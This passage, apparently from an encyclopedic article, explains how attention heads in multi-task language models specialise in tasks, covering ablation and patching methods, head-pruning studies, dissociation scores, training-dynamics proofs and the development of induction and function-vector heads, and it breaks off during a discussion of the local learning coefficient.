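# Task specialisation of attention heads in multi-task language models and its use for steering

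## Attention heads and what it means for one to specialise in a task

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. The heads work in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted a total of 234 heads and feed-forward blocks in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, both small models.

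A single multi-task language model can translate, add numbers, write code and answer exam questions. It might use all of its attention heads for every task, or each task might depend on a few heads of its own. In the second case, an engineer could weaken or strengthen one ability by turning a few heads down or up, without retraining the model. Whether tasks have their own heads depends a good deal on what "specialise" means, which is easier to settle once it is clear what a head computes.

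### How a head works

The model holds a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 model), for each token in the text. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

A head multiplies the vector xᵢ at each position i by three matrices, whose entries training has set, and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j (multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results), divides by the square root of the key's length dₖ, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

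Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. If the only two available positions have scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The dot products are divided by √dₖ because they tend to be large for long vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

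The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and multiplies the result by an output projection W_O, which brings it back to the length of the residual stream. For all positions at once, the part before the projection is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices. Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, while the value matrix and the output projection settle what arrives.

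Vaswani and colleagues described the last step differently, as joining the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product equals a sum, Σₕ W_Oʰrʰ, with one term for each head. This equivalence makes the experiments in this field possible. Since all heads in a layer take the same input, an experimenter can delete or rescale one term without changing the layer's other terms. Later layers, however, receive an altered residual stream, and most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer (layer normalisation), so the effect of one contribution depends on the size of the rest. Additivity is therefore exact within a layer but at best approximate for the model's final answer.

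### Turning heads down and off

A gate is a number that multiplies a head's output. With two heads, the layer adds

output = g₁·h₁ + g₂·h₂

to the residual stream. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and suppose, unrealistically, that a head's output has just two entries, support for "Rome" and support for "Paris". Let h₁ = (3, 0) and h₂ = (1, 2).

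| Intervention | Output | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|
| None (g₁ = g₂ = 1) | (4, 2) | Rome |
| Halve head 1 (g₁ = 0.5) | (2.5, 2) | Rome, narrowly |
| Remove head 1 (g₁ = 0) | (1, 2) | Paris |
| Remove head 2 (g₂ = 0) | (3, 0) | Rome |
| Replace h₁ by its average over many prompts, say (2, 2) | (3, 4) | Paris |
| Replace h₁ by its output on "The Louvre is in", say (0, 3) | (1, 5) | Paris |

Setting a gate to 0 is zero ablation, the simplest form of knock-out. Its weakness is that zero is an arbitrary value for the head's output. A head may contribute roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may rely on it, so removing it can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. In the example, the average (2, 2) still supports city names in general, and only the preference for Rome disappears.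 As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the set of prompts and preserves whatever is constant. The choice of prompts therefore matters when studying tasks. If a head's output only signals that the task is translation, an average over translation prompts will keep that signal, and the knock-out will look harmless.

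The last row of the table is activation patching, in which the experimenter saves a head's output from one run and inserts it into another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. The experimenter can insert the output from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt to see whether the behaviour breaks, or insert the original output into a run on the altered prompt to see whether the behaviour returns. Resample ablation works in the first direction, but takes the replacement from some other input, and researchers usually average the effect over many replacements. Patching is more selective than ablation because the experimenter can choose two prompts that differ in only one respect.

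### The pruning studies of 2019

Two papers from 2019 are the starting point. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models whose encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, has 48 heads. They gave each head a gate, added a penalty on the number of open gates and continued training. Almost all the gates settled at 0 or 1. For English to Russian, closing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, by 0.15 points. The full model scored a little under 30. The last heads to close had recognisable roles, such as placing most of their weight on the neighbouring token or linking a verb to its subject. But the encoder's weights kept changing while the gates closed, and some roles moved from one head to another, so some of the ten remaining heads had taken on roles that other heads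 performed before.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. Removing a single head significantly changed the BLEU score for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads in an English-to-French model, and for four of those the score rose. Removing many heads together did more damage. They could prune about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, an early Google language model, before performance suffered noticeably; beyond that it fell sharply. A head that has little effect when removed alone may therefore matter once other heads are gone.

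*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why specialisation and safe pruning might go together: dividing a fixed number of key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations that a layer has to represent. The 2019 results established that heads are unequal, but they could not establish that different tasks need different heads, because each model performed only one task, either translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

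### Two kinds of multi-task model

Specialisation requires a network that performs more than one task. In the older arrangement, researchers train a shared network on several labelled datasets together and put a small output network, also called a head, on top for each task. In *What's in Your Head?*, Geva, Katz and colleagues (2021) studied what these output heads do with inputs meant for another task. For example, when one output head generated the result of a calculation, another that was trained to extract passages picked out the calculation's arguments. Each output head is assigned its task by design, but researchers have to find out whether an attention head belongs to a task, because it sits inside the shared network and the inputs of every task pass through it. From here on, "head" means attention head.

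Newer, general-purpose language models have a single output layer and take their task from the prompt. They come with no list of tasks, so researchers decide what counts as a separate task, usually by picking benchmarks. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose mathematics, code generation, swearing and rhyming.

### Four claims in one word

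Someone who says that a head specialises in arithmetic may mean that the head is active when the model does arithmetic, that the model fails at arithmetic without it, that the model can still do other tasks without it, or that the head can do arithmetic with the other heads removed. Each of these claims needs a different experiment.

A head's activity is the easiest sign of specialisation to observe and the least informative. Vaswani and colleagues based their 2017 remark that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks" on inspecting attention weights. Two years later, Jain and Wallace obtained identical predictions from dramatically different attention weights, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often had minimal effect (both recounted in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng, 2026). Conversely,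 Voita and colleagues found that, in the first encoder layer, the head that contributed most to the model's predictions did not concentrate its weight on any single token, so a search for striking attention patterns would have missed it.

Necessity calls for a knock-out. Bair and colleagues measure a head's importance for a task as the accuracy of the intact model minus its accuracy with the head set to zero. A drop is hard to interpret on its own, since removing any large set of components does some damage. Hence the random-head control: remove an equal number of randomly chosen heads and compare. Li and Subramani, who remove heads and feed-forward blocks together, match their control set in number and in type of component, draw it from outside the set under test, and define

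necessity = (accuracy with the control set removed − accuracy with the task's set removed) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80%, and removing the control set leaves 70% while removing the task's own set leaves 30%, necessity is 0.5. They found low values for a test of Boolean logic, although the same components recurred from example to example. A low value does not show that the components play no role. When either of two heads can supply the answer, removing one changes nothing, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. Other components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, an effect that gives *The Hydra Effect* (2023) its name.

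A task may need a head only because every task needs it. Bair and colleagues therefore call a head "task-specific" only if removing it substantially harms one task and barely affects unrelated ones, and they call heads that matter for many tasks "universal". Specificity therefore has to be measured by comparing tasks, and *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) does this with a dissociation score. Li and Subramani measure how much removing a task's own components harms it, then subtract the average harm from removing other tasks' components. Across six tasks and five models, the difference was very small, at 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. Their sets consist largely of feed-forward blocks, so the result is stronger evidence against the specificity of heads and blocks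 together than against that of heads alone. It still shows that components can pass a necessity test, including a random control, while being barely specific to any one task.

A sufficiency test reverses the knock-out by keeping a few chosen components, removing the rest, and checking whether the behaviour survives. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of proteins, does this by setting all the other components to zero. Bair and colleagues tried something similar in preliminary experiments, keeping the task-specific heads and removing most of the others, and performance was quite poor. The heads they found were therefore necessary but not sufficient, and "the arithmetic heads" is shorthand for heads the model needs for arithmetic.

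A head can also be called "sufficient" in a weaker sense, if patching its output from the original run into a run on an altered prompt restores the original answer. The rest of the network is still active, so this shows only that the head can carry the deciding information. A head that is sufficient in this sense may not be necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows in an idealised model that patching in any one of several redundant components can flip a decision, but removing only one of them does not.

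### Task, operation, format and topic

Even a head that passes all these tests may perform an operation that the task requires, rather than specialise in the task itself. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. This is useful in prose, code and tables. Li and Subramani cite work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. In that work, 78% of the heads that the model used to work out who receives an object in a sentence were also used to solve a puzzle about coloured objects. If the experimenters had tested only the first task, they could have concluded that these heads were specific to it. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies heads by operation, in four stages from recalling knowledge to preparing the wording of an answer.

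Format is another confounder, because prompts in a benchmark tend to share a language and a layout, and a head may depend on those. Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts show how to separate the possibilities. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian counterpart locates components that track the language of the prompt, while patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre locates those that deal with the landmark. An easier check is to find the heads on one dataset and test them on another. Bair and colleagues identified mathematics heads with word problems from a school-level test, and removing those heads also worsened the model's performance on a separate arithmetic dataset. The wording of one benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but it remains unclear whether the heads serve mathematics or some operation on numbers that other tasks might also use.

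A head's role can change with the topic and style of the text, even when the task stays the same. Voita and colleagues trained English-to-Russian models on two kinds of text. In the model trained on standard translation-benchmark data, the best head for linking a verb to its subject put its largest weight on the right word 45% of the time, compared with 35% for a simple guess from position. In the model trained on film subtitles, the best head was right 77% of the time and the guess 45%. They suggest that subtitles require more attention to who is doing what because they are full of "I" and "you", but they did not test this. Michel and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the test text, and found that the heads' roles were more stable. The effects of removing each head on ordinary and on out-of-domain text had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended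 to matter most on the other.

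## Pruning heads in models fine-tuned on several tasks

Between 2021 and 2023, several teams looked for task-specific heads in the older kind of multi-task model. They fine-tuned a general model such as BERT by continuing its training on labelled examples of a few chosen tasks. These models are much smaller than current ones, but the teams knew which tasks they had used and in what proportion, which is hard to establish for a general-purpose model.

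### Removing one head at a time

In *Structural analysis of an all-purpose question answering model*, Micheli, Heinrich and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with 144 heads in its base version, on two question-answering datasets at once. BoolQ has about 15,000 yes/no questions, such as "Does France have a Prime Minister and a President?", each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. SQuAD 2.0 has about 151,000 questions, and the model must mark the answer in a passage or report that there is none. Both tasks share output layers. The model chooses between "yes", "no", "answer in the passage" and "no answer in the passage". If it chooses "answer in the passage", it also marks where the answer starts and ends.

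The joint model reached 76% accuracy on BoolQ and an F1 score of 81.4 on SQuAD, where F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. Models trained on only one dataset scored 79.1% on BoolQ and 81 on SQuAD. Micheli and colleagues then set each head of the joint model to zero in turn and tested both tasks. Without the head that mattered most for SQuAD, the SQuAD score fell by 5 points, while BoolQ accuracy rose by 2.5 points and nearly reached the level of the single-task model. Without the head that mattered most for BoolQ, BoolQ accuracy fell by 4 points and the SQuAD score rose by 0.67. Removing most of the other heads, one at a time, did not hurt performance.

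Only one head was among the most important 10% for both tasks. Two random lists of 14 heads (10% of 144) would share one or two on average, so the overlap suggests that the two rankings are unrelated, rather than that the tasks depend on separate sets of heads.

The single-task models help explain the gain on BoolQ. The head that mattered most for SQuAD in the joint model also mattered most in the SQuAD-only model and was the third most useful head in the BoolQ-only model, so it was apparently suited to either task. Joint training used 13 SQuAD examples for every BoolQ example, and Micheli and colleagues suspect that this imbalance led the head to specialise in SQuAD.

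Because the two tasks share their output layers, a less interesting explanation is also possible. A head that makes the model more likely to answer with text from the passage would help with SQuAD and hurt BoolQ, even if it played no part in finding the answer. Micheli and colleagues showed that a BERT with only two layers can tell the two kinds of question apart, so the joint model should not need many heads for this, though it could still use one.

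The experiments covered only two tasks, and the paper acknowledges that fine-tuning is brittle and that results should be averaged over several runs. When the training was repeated with the larger version of RoBERTa, the joint model's deficit on BoolQ shrank from 3.1 points to 0.8. The changes of 5 and 4 points are also the largest of 144 measurements on each task, so luck probably inflates them somewhat. Other work does support the general claim that removing heads can help. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found that removing a sparse set of heads can significantly improve a large language model's performance on a given task without further training. It cites earlier work by Held and Yang, who improved a multilingual model in a target language by pruning the heads that interfered with it.

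### Ranking heads by gradient

Testing heads one by one takes a full evaluation for every head and every task, and it misses heads that cover for one another. Michel and colleagues had already proposed a cheaper measure in 2019. Give head h a gate ξₕ, which is 1 in the intact model. For an input x with correct answer y, the loss L(x, y) is the number that training tries to make small. The derivative ∂L/∂ξₕ tells how quickly the loss changes when the gate starts to close. The importance score is the average size of this derivative over examples of the task:

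Iₕ = E |∂L(x, y) / ∂ξₕ|

One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all heads at once. Michel and colleagues also found that pruning heads in order of this score preserved performance better than pruning them in order of the single-head results.

They found the absolute value crucial. If the derivative is 0.3 on half of the examples and −0.3 on the other half, the plain average is 0 and the head looks irrelevant, although it affects every answer. With absolute values the average is 0.3. However, the score measures only the size of a head's influence, so a head that makes the model worse at a task can rank as high as one that makes it better. The SQuAD head in Micheli's joint model might well have counted as "important" for BoolQ. The score also describes the effect of a slight change to the gate, and closing the gate completely may have a different effect.

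### The dissociation score

Chong Li, Shaonan Wang and colleagues built their method on this score in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*. They call it Important Attention-head Pruning. After fine-tuning a model on several tasks, they compute the importance of every head for each task from training examples, remove the top 30% for one task, and test all the tasks. They then restore the heads and repeat this with the next task's list. In BERT-base, the version of BERT with 144 heads, a list has 43 heads. (They also used such lists to decide which heads to go on training for each task.)

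The logic comes from the study of brain injuries. If one patient can no longer do A but can still do B, B may simply be easier. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, that explanation fails, and neurologists speak of a double dissociation. Li, Wang and colleagues express performance on task A after the removal of task B's heads, H_B, as a fraction of intact performance:

RP_A(H_B) = performance on A without H_B / performance on A of the intact model

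The dissociation score of task A is the difference between losing the other task's heads and losing its own:

D_A = RP_A(H_B) − RP_A(H_A)

With more than two tasks, the first term is the average over all the other tasks' lists. The score for a pair or group of tasks is the average of the individual scores. A pair shows a double dissociation only if both tasks have positive scores. Because small positive scores can arise by chance, Li, Wang and colleagues call specialisation "distinct" only when the average is at least 10%, a threshold they take from neuroscience.

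They used five tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. The other two tasks use a single text. In AG's News, the model predicts the topic of a news item, and in SST-2, the sentiment of a sentence. The team fine-tuned seven models on each of the ten possible pairs of tasks: GPT, GPT-2, three sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT. Every individual score was positive. The average score over the ten pairs was 13.44% for RoBERTa and 10.88% for DeBERTaV3. BERT-base passed the 10% threshold in four pairs.

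Some of the pairs in these averages are lopsided. When BERT-base learnt QNLI together with SST-2, the score was 32.87% for QNLI and 3.28% for SST-2. When it learnt SST-2 together with MNLI, SST-2 scored 0.21%. This counts as a double dissociation under the definition, but such a low score is very weak evidence that sentiment has its own heads.

### Five tasks in one model

Li, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on all five tasks together. The table shows its performance in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

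| Task | Intact model | Random 30% removed | Other tasks' heads removed (average) | Own heads removed | Dissociation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.91 | 80.68 | 64.30 | 58.23 | 7.28 |
| QQP | 87.64 | 85.42 | 74.04 | 69.43 | 5.26 |
| QNLI | 90.26 | 85.05 | 66.38 | 57.50 | 9.84 |
| AG's News | 94.50 | 93.65 | 90.48 | 80.01 | 11.07 |
| SST-2 | 92.05 | 91.23 | 85.47 | 82.45 | 3.28 |

QQP illustrates how the score is calculated. The model's performance on QQP was 71.52 without the heads for MNLI, 70.96 without those for QNLI, 76.28 without those for AG's News and 77.40 without those for SST-2, an average of 74.04. Without the heads for QQP itself, it was 69.43. Dividing the difference of 4.61 points by the intact model's 87.64 gives a score of 5.26%.

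The preprint's results table evidently swaps two scores, listing 11.07 for QNLI and 9.84 for AG's News. Recomputing the scores from the performance figures gives the reverse, as do the pairwise scores in the preprint's appendix. The table here gives the corrected values.

For each of the five tasks, pruning its own list of heads reduced performance more than pruning any other task's list, which would be unlikely if the lists were interchangeable. But the five scores average 7.3%, so the five-task model as a whole falls short of the threshold for distinct specialisation. Only AG's News reaches it.

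Most of the tasks depend largely on the same heads. Removing MNLI's heads lowered the QNLI score from 90.26 to 61.39, close to the 57.50 that resulted from removing QNLI's own heads. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 85.05. For MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2, removing the heads listed for another task did on average 69% to 76% as much damage as removing those listed for the task itself. For AG's News the figure was 28%, so topic classification comes closest to having its own heads.

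The score may understate differences when accuracy is near chance. QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and a model at 57.50% can fall only slightly further before it is guessing. The formula still counts this as keeping 64% of its performance. If we count only accuracy above 50%, QNLI keeps about 19% of its performance without its own heads and 28% without MNLI's. The gap is then wider, but most of the loss still occurs whichever list of heads is pruned.

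Removing 43 heads at once is also a large intervention; Bair and colleagues remove five, from larger models. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), which proposes another pruning method, argues that importance scores should be recomputed at every step because removing heads changes the gradients and representations. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that pruning step by step, or using a better importance score, might show more specialisation, and they call their results a lower bound. They would be right if a better ranking increased the damage to the target task more than the damage to the others, but it could also identify more heads that all the tasks need.

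### What fine-tuning adds

The random lists rule out that losing any 43 heads would do the same harm, but they don't show whether fine-tuning produced the differences between tasks or BERT already had them. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues also trained the task pairs on a frozen BERT-base, in which only the output layers learn and the attention heads stay unchanged. Only MNLI with AG's News scored above 5%. The average over the ten pairs was about 2.5%, compared with about 8.8% when the whole network could change, a reported difference of 6.32 points.

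Fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of the separation on average, but not in every pair. AG's News with SST-2 scored 3.2% in the frozen model and 3.5% in the fine-tuned one, so any separation between those two tasks was slight and already present before fine-tuning. The control also leaves open whether training the tasks jointly matters, because fine-tuning on one task at a time also changes the heads and the experiment did not test that.

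### Similar tasks or similar inputs

In BERT-base, pairs of tasks separated better when one task took two texts as input and the other took one. Their average score was 12.65%, compared with 3.02% for pairs with the same kind of input. Heads might therefore specialise in a format, such as comparing two texts, and have little to do with the task itself.

To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues turned AG's News into a two-input task, AG-Pair, in which the model decides whether two news items belong to the same topic. The dataset uses the same texts, each appearing twice, and half of the pairs match. If format drove the separation, AG-Pair should separate poorly from QNLI, which also has two inputs, and well from SST-2, which has one. But both scores changed little from the original task to AG-Pair, rising from 10.09% to 10.59% with QNLI and from 3.52% to 4.11% with SST-2.

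Format did change how much the task depended on its heads. In the models trained together with QNLI, pruning each task's own list of heads lowered AG's News from 94.13% to 85.94% and AG-Pair from 94.46% to 56.17%, which is close to guessing. The three original tasks with two inputs were similarly fragile. This is plausibly because comparing two texts requires moving information between them, which only attention can do. So the number of inputs seems to affect how much pruning hurts a task, and the task's content affects which task's heads hurt it most when pruned. The evidence for the effect of content is one converted dataset and two partner tasks.

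Li, Wang and colleagues then compared the dissociation scores with the similarity of the tasks. Their main measure of similarity uses brain scans of five people reading 384 passages. It counts two tasks as similar if the sentence representations of the models fine-tuned on them relate to the scans in a similar way. The other three measures are based either on comparing the models' sentence representations directly or on how well training on one task carries over to another. On all four measures, more similar pairs of tasks had lower dissociation scores. However, the ten pairs come from only five tasks, so the data points are not independent, and the team notes that all four measures depend on the model.

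The dissociation score depends partly on how many heads the two tasks' lists share, because a shared head is removed in both knock-outs and so cannot contribute much to the difference between them. The lists for MNLI and QNLI shared 84% of their heads, about 36 of 43, which leaves seven on each list that are not shared. MNLI and AG's News shared 58%, or 25 heads, leaving 18. MNLI's dissociation score was 1.3% when measured against QNLI's list and 9.2% when measured against the list for AG's News. These results fit the idea that heads perform operations. Judging whether a sentence follows from another and judging whether it answers a question probably require many of the same comparisons, and a head that makes them will be on both lists.

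Overlap does not fully determine the scores, because some heads on a list matter more than others. SST-2 shared more heads with MNLI (69%) than with any other task, yet its score against MNLI's list was its second highest. However, its four scores range only from 2.9% to 4.2%, so with three training runs their order may mean little.

In newer models, *ALPS* (2025) found a similar pattern when it ranked heads for general instructions, code and mathematics. The top 10% of heads for general instructions overlapped noticeably with the top 10% for code, possibly because the code dataset contains many instructions in ordinary language. The top heads for mathematics were more distinct, though some heads ranked high for all three.

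### When tasks want the same heads

The conclusion of He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, seems to contradict all this. They fine-tuned BERT on five linguistic annotation tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, two kinds of grammatical parsing, and working out who did what to whom. They first trained a separate model for each task, pruning its heads during training with a penalty on open gates, like the one Voita and colleagues had used. Between 41% and 53% of the heads remained, depending on the task, with little or no loss of accuracy. Largely the same heads remained in all five models. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation in how much the models used each head ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

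When He and Choi trained one model on all five tasks without pruning, it did slightly worse on every task than the separate models, by 0.07 to 0.63 points. They propose that some heads are naturally good at many things, as stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue. On this view, training on one task can specialise such a head, but training on several dissimilar tasks changes it in conflicting ways. In support, they found heads in BERT that could identify certain grammatical relations before any fine-tuning. One identified the main word of a sentence 96% of the time.

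The disagreement with Li, Wang and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their lists of heads also overlap heavily, by 58% to 84%, compared with about 30% for random lists of the same length. They measured how much harm the remaining differences do, whereas He and Choi measured which heads a task keeps. He and Choi did not remove one task's heads and test the others, so even with the high correlations they found, a few heads could matter far more to one task than to the rest. The choice of tasks may also contribute. He and Choi regard their five tasks as very different in nature, but all involve annotating the grammar or meaning of words and phrases in a sentence, and such tasks should separate poorly because of the similarity effect.

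Competition for shared heads would also explain a result in RoBERTa. Micheli and colleagues found that the third most useful head for BoolQ when the model was fine-tuned on BoolQ alone became the most harmful one for BoolQ when SQuAD was added to the training data. This result comes from one head in one training run, but it suggests that a head's specialisation can depend on which other tasks the model learns and how much data each task has.

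## How specialisation arises during training

Pruning a trained model can reveal which heads a task depends on, but not how they acquired that role. In a simple enough model, researchers can prove what training does to each head.

### A proof that heads divide up tasks

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single attention layer that learns several linear-regression tasks at once. A prompt contains L examples, each pairing an input vector x with an output vector y. The outputs are linear functions of the inputs plus noise. The coefficients change from one prompt to the next, so the model has to infer them from the examples to predict the outputs for a new input vector q. Performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

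Apart from a rotation of the data, the problem consists of separate tasks, each with its own block of dᵢ inputs and its own output. With three tasks and 30 inputs, for example, inputs 1 to 10 determine output 1, inputs 11 to 20 determine output 2, and inputs 21 to 30 determine output 3. Every prompt contains all three tasks.

Under the paper's assumptions, two numbers describe how a head treats task i. Call them the matching strength ωᵢ and the output strength μᵢ. The head gives example l the score

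sₗ = Σᵢ ωᵢ (xₗ,ᵢ · qᵢ)

where xₗ,ᵢ and qᵢ are the parts of the example and of the new input that belong to task i. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights pₗ, and the head adds μᵢ Σₗ pₗ yₗ,ᵢ to the prediction for task i. A head with large ω₁ and μ₁ and zeros elsewhere therefore predicts output 1 from the examples whose first ten inputs most resemble those of q.

The model has at least as many heads as tasks. At the start of training, all matching strengths are equal and very small. The output strengths are also very small, but for each task one head's output strength is larger than any other's by at least a fixed fraction. Chen and colleagues prove that training from this starting point passes through three phases. During the warm-up, the loss barely falls while the gap between each task's leading head and the other heads grows. In the emergence phase, the leading head's strengths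 rise steeply and the loss on the task drops. In the convergence phase, the leading head's strengths settle at the best values for a single head trained on that task alone, and the other heads' output strengths for the task become negligible.

Chen and colleagues call this outcome task allocation. The head that leads on a task at the start of training still leads at the end. Each head finishes with one task only if a different head leads on each task at the start, as in the paper's simulation with three heads and three tasks. A head that leads on no task ends up contributing almost nothing, which is one way a network could acquire heads that researchers can later remove with little loss of performance.

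Two approximate equations for the warm-up explain why a small lead grows. Marking the leading head with a star and comparing it with any other head,

d/dt log(ωᵢ\* / ωᵢ) ≈ (λᵢ / √dₑ) (μᵢ\* − μᵢ)

d/dt log(μᵢ\* / μᵢ) ≈ λᵢ dᵢ (ωᵢ\* − ωᵢ)

where λᵢ is the strength of the task's signal and dₑ is the length of the head's keys. A change in how a head matches examples can improve the prediction for task i only if the head contributes to that prediction. Training therefore improves the matching fastest in the head with the largest output strength. Better matching makes that head's output more useful, so training raises its output strength faster too, and the lead feeds on itself. The heads also interfere with one another, because they all add to the same prediction, but early in training the interference is about the same for every head and drops out of the comparison.

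The warm-up lasts longer for noisier tasks and smaller starting weights. Judging by the loss alone, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, although the lead that produces it had been growing from the start.

Dividing up the tasks also makes the model more accurate. For the simulation's settings of 30 inputs, 100 examples and no noise, the paper's approximate formulas give the three-head model 21% of the error of a model that always predicts zero, and the best possible single head 45%. The three-head model has less error because each head can weight the examples to suit one task, while a single head must weight them the same way for all three.

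A real language model breaks most of the assumptions. It has feed-forward blocks, and it also has many layers, layer normalisation and information about word order, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. The proof also starts from weights that already line up with the tasks' blocks of inputs, which random weights would not. A language model probably has far more tasks than heads. The paper does not analyse training in that case, but it does construct a solution in which each head handles several tasks almost as well as possible.

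The independence of the regression tasks matters most here, because nothing a head does for one task helps with another. Specialising in a task is therefore the same as specialising in an operation. In language the two can differ, and the proof does not show which one training favours. It does show that ordinary training can divide tasks among heads without anyone designing the division, and that small initial differences can decide which head gets which task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) extends the theory to another simplified model, in which the heads' outputs count equally, and also examines attention functions that can effectively switch some heads off.

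### How an induction head works

In language models, the heads whose formation researchers know best are induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose that a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, and that each word is one token. The model has to do two things in two different layers:

1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer puts its attention on the previous position and copies information about "Ada" into the residual stream. The vector at "Lovelace" now also records which word came before it.
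2. At the second "Ada", the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query for positions whose preceding word was "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" matches, so the head copies "Lovelace" and makes it the likely next word.

An induction head needs at least two layers, because at first the vector at "Lovelace" contains nothing about "Ada" for the query to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the mechanism in a model with just two attention layers of one head each and no feed-forward blocks, trained to recall labels from a list of item–label pairs. An induction head has the same architecture as any other head and acquires its role entirely through training.

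*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads do much more than copy, and that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. The paper defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences, because the mechanism is hard to read from the weights of large models. Part of the evidence was that the heads appeared in training just as the models became better at using earlier text. Removing the heads also weakened that ability.

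How much induction heads appear to matter depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, so a model scores well if it benefits from a longer context. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead gave models ten worked examples of a task and a new question. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads, as long as they kept the function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate.

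### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined how the two kinds of head develop. They used seven Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), and scored every head for both behaviours at eight checkpoints per model. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes to the right token when a random sequence is repeated. Its function-vector score measures how much its average output on prompts with correct examples helps the model on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers.

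In all seven models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads with the highest final function-vector scores started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that finished as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a simple mechanism that some heads learn first and lose once a more effective one develops. Alternatively, the heads may carry out both mechanisms at the end of training, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention serves several purposes. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance substantially. But the first explanation does not explain why some function-vector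 heads never had high induction scores.

The order in which the heads appear does not show whether function-vector heads need induction heads in order to form or simply take longer to learn. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. This could distinguish the two possibilities, but they did not run the test. They also average each head's score over 37 tasks, so the high-scoring heads help with many tasks. A head that switches from induction to function vectors therefore changes the operation it performs, but this does not show that it has specialised in one task, as heads do in Chen and colleagues' proof.

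### Heads that diverge, and heads that change roles

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, wanted to follow specialisation without first deciding what each head does. They studied a small language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, and tracked a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. To estimate it, they make small random changes to the weights w\* at a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises on average:

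λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at w\*)

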